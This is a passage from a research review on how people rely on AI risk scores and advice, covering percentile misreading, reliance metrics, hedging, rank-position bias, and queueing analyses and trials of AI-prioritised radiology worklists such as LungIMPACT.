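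A different risk with reference-group scores is that people read a percentile as a probability. In *Evaluating the impact of a new educational tool* (Driver, Kuo and colleagues, 2022), 325 students imagined receiving genetic scores for alcohol use disorder at the 30th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A third of them first visited a website that explained genetic scores.

| Percentile shown | Compared the risk correctly with the average, no explanation | Took the percentile for a probability, no explanation | Took the percentile for a probability, after the explanation |
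|---|---|---|---|
| 30th | 87.0% | 73.2% | 63.1% |
| 50th | 70.6% | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| 75th | 85.3% | 77.1% | 66.4% |

Most students understood the relative meaning of the score, but most also agreed that a person at the 75th percentile had a chance of just over 75% of developing the disorder. The explanation reduced this error but didn't come close to eliminating it, perhaps because students spent an average of less than two minutes on the website.

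This mistake would be serious where positives are rare. The software flaw mentioned earlier had a 10% chance of attack and ranked at about the 88th percentile, so someone who mistook its percentile for a probability would overestimate the chance of attack almost ninefold. A ventile looks less like a probability, which may protect against the error, but Driver and colleagues did not test one. Their students were also reading hypothetical results for the first time, unlike professionals who work with 1-to-20 scores.

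Ratios to the average seem harder to understand than percentiles. In interviews for *Design and user experience testing of a polygenic score report*, people recognised and understood verbal descriptions and percentiles most often, and many did not understand the odds ratio. One participant said that a ratio of 1.1 made her risk feel twice as high as someone else's. The jurors' trouble with "three-quarters" fits this pattern. So evidence that people misread ratios shouldn't count against all relative reports. None of these experiments tested a batch rank.

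### What users prefer

*Improving Our Risk Communication* (Blais, Babchishin and Hanson, 2021) reports that practitioners who assess offenders have an "overwhelming preference" for categories such as low, moderate and high, but agree little about what the categories mean. Attempts to standardise the categories have had limited success. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) applied two risk tools with a common set of five levels to 1,404 men who had committed sexual offences. The two tools agreed on a man's level in just over a third of cases. Hogan and Olver also describe a clinic where adopting the five levels would have moved 45% of the people in one study from the lowest category to the middle one, with no change in their scores. They add that people also interpret ratios, percentiles and reoffending rates inconsistently.

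British clinicians expressed the opposite preference in interviews about OxSATS, a tool that estimates the probability of suicide in the 6 and 12 months after a patient harms themselves. Of the 15 doctors and nurses interviewed for *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* (Ouaret Sorr and Ryland, 2026), 11 preferred percentages to categories, which some criticised as misleading and outdated. They also wanted clearer guidance on how high a percentage should cause concern.

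The clinicians then used the tool on two invented patients. They generally accepted its ranking of which patient was at higher risk, although both specialists in older people's care thought the order should be reversed. More than half thought the percentage for the higher-risk patient was too low. So although most clinicians preferred percentages in principle, they accepted the ranking more readily than the percentage. Ouaret Sorr and Ryland did not offer them ranks or percentiles as an alternative, and the interviews could not show whether either kind of report would improve their decisions.

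Liking a format is a poor sign of understanding it. Over 90% of the students who saw the website about genetic scores found its risk display helpful, but about two-thirds of them mistook percentiles for probabilities.

### Measuring reliance before and after advice

Measures of reliance usually compare a person's answers before and after the AI's advice. Only cases where the first answer differs from the AI's are informative, because someone who already agrees with the AI doesn't have to decide whether to follow it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) sort these cases into four groups in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*.

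| | The person adopts the AI's answer | The person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer is better | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| The AI's answer is no better | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

They then calculate two rates:

use of good advice = correct reliance on the AI / (correct reliance on the AI + under-reliance)

resistance to bad advice = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance).

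An ideal user would always follow good advice and always reject bad advice. Bo and colleagues define the appropriate reliance ratio as the rate at which people follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often, so they aren't telling them apart.

The ratio of the rate at which people follow good advice to the rate at which they follow bad advice can rise even when they reject more good advice. Suppose people follow 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice, and a warning lowers these figures to 60% and 40%. The ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5, but the difference stays at 20 percentage points. The warning has reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance by the same amount. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

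When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose a reviewer first gives a case a 10% chance of being positive, sees the assistant's figure of 30% and settles on 25%. The reviewer has moved three quarters of the way to the assistant's figure, so the weight given to the advice is 0.75. For probabilities, this weight is a better measure of reliance than a count of changed answers, although one case isn't enough to tell whether the reviewer moved too far. The measure doesn't work for a rank, which gives the reviewer no probability to move towards. A fair comparison of the two kinds of report would need an outcome that both can affect, such as how many positives a reviewer finds in a batch with and without the assistant.

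In an experiment with 400 people, Bo and colleagues used their measures to test three ways of curbing over-reliance on GPT-4o. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. The researchers supplied right and wrong advice on the logic questions equally often. Participants got 36.0% of these questions right alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

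The first method added a standard disclaimer to the advice, the second highlighted words the model was less certain about, and the third left out the final answer so that people had to work it out. On the logic questions, both the highlighting and the missing answer made people resist bad advice more often. Both methods also seemed to make people use good advice less often, though that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the reliance ratio, and no method improved it for the jars. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer.

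### Probabilities beside an AI's answer

If an assistant shows how confident it is, reviewers should follow its confident answers more readily than its doubtful ones. Cao, Liu and Huang tested this in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each person judged 15 images of skin marks as benign or cancerous, first alone and then with a model that classified 12 of them correctly. One group saw only the model's answer. Two others also saw its confidence as a percentage, which was raw for one group and calibrated for the other. The last group saw a calibrated frequency, such as a statement that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

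Only the group shown frequencies changed their answers more often when the model was more confident. In the two groups shown percentages, the figure had no detectable influence. Yet the frequencies did not reduce over-reliance. When participants were right at first and the model was wrong, they adopted its answer in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies, 14 of 23 with calibrated percentages, 12 of 24 with raw percentages and 8 of 18 with no confidence figure. With only about a dozen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. The frequency statement also described how the model would perform on similar images, so it differed from the percentages in more than format.

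*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with written explanations in two experiments. In one, 100 students solved visual pattern-completion puzzles, and in the other, 80 students answered LSAT questions. The AI was right on six of the ten problems in each experiment. The researchers measured how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and how often they gave the right answer when it was wrong.

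| Problem | What accompanied the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT questions | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

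On the visual puzzles, probabilities had the highest recovery rate of the formats tested, but the differences between formats were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly, at 60.5% with probabilities and at least 53.5% with every other form of AI help. The explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, so one system's errors may have been easier to spot.

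Participants in these two experiments answered only once, with the AI's answer already in view, so a low recovery rate does not by itself show over-reliance. People without AI help solved only 24.6% of the visual puzzles, so many of those who failed to correct the AI would probably have been wrong anyway. Casolin and colleagues raise this objection to studies without an unaided first answer.

The LSAT results showed the opposite pattern. People were significantly more accurate with explanations (72.5%) than with probabilities (47.0%). Those who saw probabilities would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, which would have scored 60%. They rejected almost half of its right answers, which looks more like under-reliance. The probabilities did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

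People may use even informative probabilities poorly if they have to decide for themselves how to apply them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% under a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the participant's answer. That is 9 percentage points higher than the same participants achieved. The researchers applied the rule afterwards to existing responses, so it needs testing on new people. The result suggests that an assistant could use its probabilities to flag the cases that most need human judgement, instead of leaving reviewers to interpret every figure.

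Users found probabilities clearer than explanations on the visual puzzles but less clear on the LSAT questions. The probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy on the visual puzzles.

### Base rates and lopsided advice

People's neglect of base rates can interact with the AI's own errors about base rates. Cao and colleagues told participants that about one in five skin marks would be cancerous, yet participants judged 59% of the images to be cancer before seeing any advice. An assistant that exaggerates how common positive cases are could reinforce this tendency or make people stop listening to its advice.

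von Felten and colleagues found some of both. They asked 46 people to diagnose invented patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. The instructions described colds as very common and dengue as very rare in Europe. Each person worked with two models. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue, so the second diagnosed dengue too often. They chose the cases so that each model was right half the time.

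When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one. The unbalanced model therefore caused much more under-reliance and somewhat less over-reliance. Some of the under-reliance may have been sensible, since anyone who believed dengue was very rare had good reason to doubt repeated diagnoses of it.

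The unbalanced model still made people more likely to choose dengue after they saw its advice, and over many cases they began to choose dengue more often even before the advice appeared. A reviewer who works with a badly calibrated assistant every day might learn its errors in the same way and repeat them in cases the assistant has not assessed.

The AI gave a diagnosis each time without a probability or rank, so the experiment cannot show which kind of report would have caused less harm. In theory, this error should affect ranks less than probabilities, because training on too many dengue cases should act much like a change in the base rate, which makes probabilities inaccurate but preserves their order.

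### Hedges

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" works somewhat like a flag, because it marks an answer as needing attention without showing how doubtful it is. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges with 210 people who read recorded conversations in which a human told an AI which puzzle pieces to place. The readers could not see which pieces the AI had chosen, and had to decide whether to accept each move or step in. The table leaves out a fifth group, which could see the AI's board.

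| Message from the AI | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With the description, and hedges wherever the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |

People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The description helped them catch errors, and well-placed hedges helped further with little downside. But the researchers used their knowledge of which moves were wrong to place those hedges, and no real assistant has that knowledge.

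Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did more harm than good. Compared with the description alone, they lowered readers' acceptance of wrong moves by about 7 percentage points and of right moves by about 18. On the moves in this experiment, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating its right choices from its wrong ones (an AUC of 0.5). Readers still became more sceptical of the marked moves, many of which were right, so hedges meant to reduce over-reliance led them to rely on the model too little.

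Poelitz and colleagues review earlier research with similar findings. Kim and colleagues found that hedged answers made people less willing to accept an AI's advice but no more accurate. Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed it, but that the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they followed it. Reviewers who learn how their cases turned out may therefore come to rely on an assistant more appropriately than people in a short experiment do, whatever form its reports take.

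### Position in a ranked list

These experiments on AI advice all presented one case at a time, so they cannot show how a reviewer treats the third case in a list of ten. The evidence on that comes from people choosing among ranked candidates, such as search engine results. People mostly click on results near the top of the page, but those results are usually also the most relevant, so clicks alone don't prove that people favour a high position for its own sake. Researchers can separate the effect of position from that of relevance by changing the order of the results.

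When police search a database for a print from a crime scene, the software returns a list of similar prints, with the most similar first, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. In one study, researchers rearranged 3,680 of these lists before 23 fingerprint examiners received them as part of their normal work. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was one.

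The extra attention to the top print was reasonable, because the best candidate is usually first and the examiners had no reason to think anyone had changed the order. But examiners who declared a match that didn't exist relied too heavily on the ranking. The opposite danger is that reviewers will read low-ranked cases carelessly. The analogy with case review is imperfect, because a fingerprint search normally has at most one correct match, while a batch of scans or referrals can contain several positives or none.

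Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment gave a weaker result. They showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and three similar faces that facial-recognition software had supposedly found. The faces appeared in random order, but the first always had a confidence score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. People rated the first face most similar to the robber, at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.6 for the second and 3.2 for the third. But the 110 people who identified one of the three as the robber chose the first, second and third faces about equally often.

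The top face always had the highest score, so the experiment also cannot separate the effect of a face's position (a relative report) from the effect of its individual score. Varying position and score independently would have allowed this. Most participants did badly on a test of what they remembered reading, so some may have paid little attention to the scores.

The order of a list can influence people in two ways. They may never look at the lower items, or they may look at everything and still defer to the order. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) reports a hiring experiment designed to rule out the first. Its 1,079 participants each chose four candidates from ranked lists of ten, and the page showed all ten without scrolling so that people were more likely to consider everyone. In case review, skipping the lower items is sometimes intended, because reviewers with limited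 time are supposed to stop partway down the list. Deferring to the order is harder to justify, because a reviewer who opens a case should judge it on its contents.

Favouring the top of the list does the most harm when the order there is close to arbitrary. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a hiring tool that shows a set of possible ranks for each candidate instead of a single position. The candidates it put forward generally agreed poorly with those from a ranking by single scores, which suggests that small uncertainties can determine who appears first. If recruiters favour the first few names, those uncertainties can also determine who gets the job. Rank intervals or bands of tied cases might reduce this preference for the top by showing reviewers which differences to ignore, but the tool's designers only discussed the tool with a focus group and did not measure its effect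 on hiring decisions.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint service that is considering removing the software's scores and shuffling the candidates before an examiner sees them. Hiding the order and scores does little harm when the examiner will compare every candidate anyway. In case review, it would defeat the purpose of a ranking meant to get urgent cases read first. Where urgency doesn't matter, an office could use the ranking to choose which 30 of its 250 cases to read, then present those 30 in random order without their scores. This would keep reviewers from deferring to a case's position in the ranking, but they would also lose whatever help the scores gave them with individual cases.

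## Trials and field studies of AI-ordered radiology worklists

Hospital computers record when each scan arrives and when a radiologist finishes the report, so radiology is a good place to study what happens when an AI reorders a worklist. Most studies measure the time saved for the patients the AI prioritizes. Queueing theory predicts how large that saving can be and how much longer everyone else waits.

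### Waiting times in a queue with priority

Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, on average one every 12.5 minutes. Reading times average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, with many short reads and a few long ones. The radiologist is therefore busy 80% of the time. An AI flags 10% of the scans. The radiologist always finishes the current scan, then takes a flagged one if any is waiting.

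Virtamo derives the average wait for each group in *Priority queues*. Here ρ is the share of the radiologist's time spent reading (0.80), ρ₁ is the share spent on flagged scans (0.08), and R is the average time a new scan waits for the read in progress to finish. A new scan finds the radiologist busy 80% of the time. Because read times are exponentially distributed, the read in progress then has 10 minutes left on average, however long it has already lasted, so R is 0.80 × 10 = 8 minutes.

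Everyone in order of arrival: W = R / (1 − ρ) = 8 / 0.20 = 40 minutes

Flagged scans: W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁) = 8 / 0.92 = 8.7 minutes

Other scans: W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)) = 8 / (0.92 × 0.20) = 43.5 minutes

A flagged scan waits only for the current read and for earlier flagged scans. An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime.

The average over all scans is still 0.10 × 8.7 + 0.90 × 43.5 = 40 minutes. This is an example of Kleinrock's conservation law. The amount of unread work depends on what has arrived and how fast the radiologist reads, not on the reading order, so a shorter wait for one group means a longer wait for another. Strictly, the law weights each group by its reading time. If flagged scans take longer to read than the others, putting them first raises the average wait per scan.

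A positive scan that the AI misses therefore waits 43.5 minutes instead of 40. This delay is easy to overlook in an average. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculate the average wait of all positive cases as

sensitivity × W₁ + (1 − sensitivity) × W₂,

where sensitivity is the share of positives that the AI flags. With a sensitivity of 90%, the average positive waits 12.2 minutes, a saving of almost 28 minutes, although one positive in ten waits longer than before.

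Both the saving and the delay depend heavily on how busy the radiologist is. The table gives average waits in minutes, with the flagged share fixed at 10%.

| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Order of arrival | Flagged scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 80% | 40.0 | 8.7 | 43.5 |
| 95% | 190.0 | 10.5 | 209.9 |

In a quiet department, an AI flag hardly shortens a case's wait because the queue is already short. In a very busy department, a flagged case is read three hours sooner, but a positive case that the AI misses waits 20 minutes longer than it would have without the AI.

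The share of scans flagged also affects waiting times. If the AI flagged half of all scans in the department that is busy 80% of the time, flagged scans would wait 13.3 minutes and the others 66.7 minutes. Interrupting the current read for each flagged scan makes less difference. Flagged scans would then wait 0.9 minutes and the others 44.3 minutes, including interruptions, according to the formulas in *The M/M/1 system with priorities*.

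### Flags and full rankings

Most triage tools produce only a flag, so the unflagged scans stay in order of arrival. A full ranking would treat a missed positive differently, depending on how badly the AI had misjudged it. Virtamo's formula extends to any number of priority levels:

W_k = R / ((1 − σ_(k−1))(1 − σ_k)),

where σ_k is the share of the radiologist's time spent on level k and all the levels above it. Suppose the AI sorts the same scans into twenty equal bands of risk, like ventiles, and the radiologist always takes the next scan from the highest band.

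| Where the AI places the scan | Order of arrival | Flag on the top 10% | Twenty bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest band | 40 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Third band, just below the flag | 40 | 43.5 | 9.9 |
| Tenth band | 40 | 43.5 | 20.8 |
| Lowest band | 40 | 43.5 | 166.7 |

The bands shorten the wait for a positive case that narrowly misses the flag, but a positive case in the lowest band waits almost three hours. Finer ranking is therefore a good choice if most of the cases the AI misses fall just short of the flag, but it is dangerous if the AI is sometimes confidently wrong.

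Researchers have tested full rankings mostly in simulations. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* simulated sorting chest X-rays by their predicted likelihood of being abnormal. The average turnaround time for abnormal X-rays fell by 8% to 29% in two general collections, by 21% to 28% in two tuberculosis collections, and by 8% to 13% in two COVID-19 collections. The simulation assumed that every X-ray takes the same time to read.

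In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated the worklist of a German university hospital. They found that when the AI overlooked a critical finding, the film went to the end of the list and could wait dangerously long. Setting a maximum waiting time reduced the longest waits, and the AI still shortened the average wait for critical findings. Any department that sorts its whole list could add such a limit without needing a better model.

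Flags can also delay patients whose condition the AI isn't designed to detect. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, the two tools described earlier detect blocked brain arteries and subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and skull). Patients with these conditions wait less, but those with subarachnoid haemorrhage, another dangerous kind of bleeding that neither tool is designed to detect, wait considerably longer than they would without AI. A less accurate subdural tool can shorten their wait, because it examines the same type of scan and its false alarms sometimes move a subarachnoid haemorrhage up the list.

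In a simpler version of the model with only the artery tool, patients with subdural haemorrhage are delayed by less than about 15 minutes when the tool is set to save the most time for patients with blocked arteries. If the tool is set to flag far more scans, the delay rises to about 50 minutes and patients with blocked arteries save less time. The model has one radiologist and 30-minute reads. Hospitals can rarely check these results, because they would need records of every condition in the queue and when each scan entered it.

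### Reordering the list or only sending a notification

A triage tool can move a scan that looks urgent up the list, or leave the order unchanged and notify the radiologist. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies. Systems that reordered the list cut report turnaround time by 43.7%, while those that only sent a notification cut it by 7.6%. The difference was statistically significant, but it comes from comparing different studies, and hospitals that reorder their lists may also have longer queues or more urgent cases.

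In *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, O'Neill and colleagues directly compared three ways of using an AI that looks for bleeding in the brain. Pop-up notifications and flags on the scans had no effect on waiting or turnaround times, but moving scans the AI marked positive up the list did. With reordering, those scans waited an average of 12.0 minutes, compared with 15.5 for scans marked negative, after adjustment for the length of the queue. The benefit was greatest for scans ordered as routine, probably because urgent orders were already near the front.

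The same yes-or-no judgement therefore had a measurable effect when it determined a scan's position in the list, but not when it was sent as a message. One likely reason is that busy people have to change their plans to act on a notification, whereas they can follow a reordered list without making an extra decision. The reordered list also gives them less occasion to ask whether the AI was right. Neither study measured whether radiologists were more likely to accept the AI's view of a scan at the top of the list.

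The 3.4-minute gap between positive and negative scans differs from the time saved because reordering also makes the negative scans wait longer. In the first queue example, flagged scans wait 34.8 minutes less than the others, but priority saves them only 31.3 minutes. If half of all scans are flagged, the gap is 53.3 minutes and the saving is half that.

An early deployment shows how large such gaps can be. In *Advanced machine learning in action*, Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018) describe a model that, for three months, changed head scans from "routine" to "stat" (urgent) whenever it detected bleeding. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the scans it changed and 512 minutes for those that stayed routine. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes this as a reduction from 512 to 19. Much of the difference probably was a reduction, since routine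 scans waited for hours, but a comparison with the same kind of scan before the AI was introduced would have measured it better.

### Scans for clots in the lungs

Studies of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, have produced conflicting results. Batra and colleagues found that an AI-reordered worklist shortened the turnaround for positive scans by a statistically significant 12 minutes. Schmuelling and colleagues found a 7-minute reduction that could easily have been due to chance. Rothenberg and colleagues found a fall from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, which was also not significant. The results vary even more for clots found on scans ordered for another reason. Topff and colleagues reported that the median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes, while Savage and colleagues found no significant change.

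Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) summarised these studies in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* and suspected that differences in workload were responsible. They analysed 11,252 chest scans from one American academic hospital, taken over 23 months before it introduced a triage tool and 29 months after. They also put the hospital's arrival rates, reading times and staffing into a queueing model to predict the time saved. The table gives average turnaround in minutes for scans that showed a clot.

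| | Before AI | With AI | Saving (95% confidence interval) | Saving predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

These radiologists received a new scan, of any type, every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. The tool therefore seems to have helped when there was a queue and made little difference otherwise, as the theory predicts.

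The model's prediction of 29.6 minutes assumes three radiologists, but the department usually had three or four available. With four, the model predicts almost no saving, so the match between the prediction and the data can't confirm the model very precisely. This sensitivity does support Thompson and colleagues' main point that a small change in staffing can decide whether a triage tool appears to work.

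The comparison has other weaknesses. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between busy and quiet hours is uncertain. The period with AI ran from about December 2019 to April 2022, through the COVID-19 pandemic, which could also have changed turnaround times. Thompson and colleagues excluded 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original total, because the report was recorded as finished before the scan was. Staff entered the scan times by hand.

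At this hospital, too, flagged scans took longer to read. Residents (doctors training in radiology) spent an average of 12.1 minutes on a scan with a clot and about 6 minutes on the other work in the queue. Reading the scans with clots first should therefore have raised the average wait per scan. That increase, and the delay for each patient without a clot, should have been small because scans with clots made up only 0.3% of everything these radiologists read. A tool for a rare condition can help a few people a lot while delaying everyone else by seconds, if it raises few false alarms.

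### The LungIMPACT trial

Unlike those studies, LungIMPACT assigned priority at random. It is also by far the largest test of an AI-ordered worklist described here. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners requested at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024.

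The software, qXR, checked X-rays for 29 types of abnormality and marked them on the image. Reporting staff could see these marks throughout the trial. The researchers randomly divided weekdays at each site into priority and non-priority days. On priority days, the software also sent a notification to the worklist for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. It sent no notifications on non-priority days.

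This design separates the effect of ordering from the effect of information, which ordinary before-and-after studies combine. Radiologists had the same findings about the same kinds of patient on both types of day, so a difference in outcomes should come from the ordering alone. Randomising by day also balanced out differences in staffing. However, the trial can't show whether having the AI was better than having none.

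| Median time from X-ray to | Priority days | Other days | Ratio of times (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

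The ratios compare geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very long times. Reports came about 13 hours sooner on priority days, but no later step was significantly faster. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

The median time to a CT scan is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many scans unrelated to the X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues therefore also looked only at CT scans within 14 days, and found a median of 8 days in both groups. English guidelines recommend a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and preferably on the same day. The number of scans within 72 hours was also almost the same, with 241 on priority days and 236 on other days.

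Woznitza and colleagues think the faster reports were still not fast enough to change what happened next. Hospitals had limited capacity to report films immediately and to arrange the tests that should follow. The national figures they cite support this. In April 2025, the median wait was 2 days for a report on a general practitioner's chest X-ray and 15 days for a chest CT. Even an instant report would have cut little from a path to diagnosis that takes more than six weeks.

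An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that doing better would require changing what happens after the X-ray. In that study, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. LungIMPACT did not require this change because it would then have tested the new pathway as well as the AI's ordering. Both groups could still use immediate review where local practice allowed it.

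The result is more certain for CT scans than for diagnosis. Only 558 patients had lung cancer, and the confidence interval includes a diagnosis up to 17%, or about eight days, faster. Woznitza and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a reduction of ten days. But a gain of several days is unlikely, because the report came only 13 hours sooner.

The 13-hour difference may be an overestimate. It covers nearly all patients' first X-rays, not just the ones the software marked abnormal, and under the conservation law, reordering alone can't reduce the average wait. Since a typical X-ray waited a day or two for its report, films from priority days probably shared a queue with films from other days. A flagged film from Tuesday could then overtake an ordinary one from Monday, which would shorten waits for priority days partly by lengthening them for other days. Staff may also have read films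 faster on priority days, or taken time from other work. If overtaking explains part of the gap, a hospital that used priority every day would gain less than 13 hours overall.

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals using AI on chest X-rays from general practice should not use it to prioritise worklists. They expect the same to hold for other software because qXR marked something abnormal for 503 of the 558 patients with cancer, leaving few others whom a more accurate product could have moved forward. Their conclusion does not necessarily apply to emergencies, where the next step can follow within minutes. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a study of blocked brain arteries in which AI was associated with the treatment team hearing about the scan 22 minutes sooner and starting the procedure to reopen the artery 23 minutes sooner.

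### Reordering combined with drafted reports

A study from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, published in August 2026, reports much larger gains than any of these. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They first worked without AI, in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by the AI, using a tool that drafted a report from the AI's findings. They could accept or reject each finding and edit the text.

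| | Without AI | With AI order and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to write a report | 2 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Average turnaround | 876 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Median turnaround, critical films | 563 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Median turnaround, normal films | 672 minutes | 64 minutes |

Reordering can't explain most of the improvement, because normal films went to the back of the list and were still finished ten hours sooner. The researchers attribute the improvement to priority, report templates and less administration together, and say they could not separate the effects of each.

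Faster writing can't explain most of it either. If the eight radiologists shared the films equally, each had about 132. Even if each radiologist read all 132 in one sitting, saving a minute and a half per film would let the average film finish only about 100 minutes sooner, but the average turnaround fell by 794 minutes. The rest probably reflects differences between the sessions. In the first, radiologists routinely worked from the hospital's live list, while in the second they worked through a saved set of films. The AI session also always came second, when the radiologists had already seen every film.

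"Turnaround" also has an unusual meaning here. It is counted from the start of a radiologist's session, not from the X-ray, so it doesn't show how long a patient waited.

The effect of the ordering is clearest in the difference between critical and normal films within each session. Turnaround did not differ significantly between levels of urgency without AI, but with AI, radiologists finished critical films a median of 45 minutes before normal ones. This is useful for a mixed list, although only 28 films were critical. A fairer test would give some radiologists the new order alone, some the drafts alone, some both and some neither.

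LungIMPACT changed only the order of the worklist and found no benefit beyond an earlier report. The Singapore researchers changed the order, how reports were written and the working conditions all at once, and they stopped measuring when the report was finished. Their results therefore aren't evidence that LungIMPACT would have succeeded with better ordering. But if draft reports save radiologists time, they can shorten the queue for everybody, which reordering can't do.

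### Speed and diagnostic accuracy

Turnaround time does not measure whether a report is correct. A radiologist who trusts an AI too much could look more efficient, since agreeing takes less time than checking. In Singapore, the median time for a film that the AI classified as normal fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. The study did not assess accuracy, so the drop could reflect less unnecessary typing or less careful reading. The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of the films, so they were not simply accepting its drafts. They added a finding that the AI had missed in only 3.1%. This may mean that the AI missed little, or that people are better at rejecting a suggested finding than at noticing one that is missing.

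There is some direct evidence that reordering need not harm accuracy. In 2025, Kim, Jang and Oh reported that after their hospital introduced AI software, radiologists read scans showing bleeding in the brain considerably earlier in the day, with no loss of diagnostic performance. As in most such studies, the radiologists received the AI's findings along with its ordering, so a benefit from the findings could have hidden some harm from the reordering.

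LungIMPACT avoids that problem for timing, but its accuracy data combine both groups. The AI and the final report disagreed about at least one finding in 30.3% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found something that needed action in 4,994 (19%). Reporters said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly, but Woznitza and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms might lead reporters to stop taking the software seriously or make them less alert to X-rays it marks as normal.

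The same data suggest that accuracy matters far more than reading order for patients with lung cancer. When both the AI and the human report called the X-ray abnormal, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days. For the 53 patients whose X-ray the AI marked abnormal but the human report called normal, it was 106 days. Some of these cases may reflect under-reliance on a correct AI warning, but others probably don't, because the AI may have marked something other than the tumour, and the researchers knew of only a few definite human reporting errors. Even if only a minority of these patients could have been diagnosed earlier, each might have been diagnosed weeks sooner, whereas prioritisation shortened the typical wait for a report by 13 hours.

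## Cases ranked low or left unread

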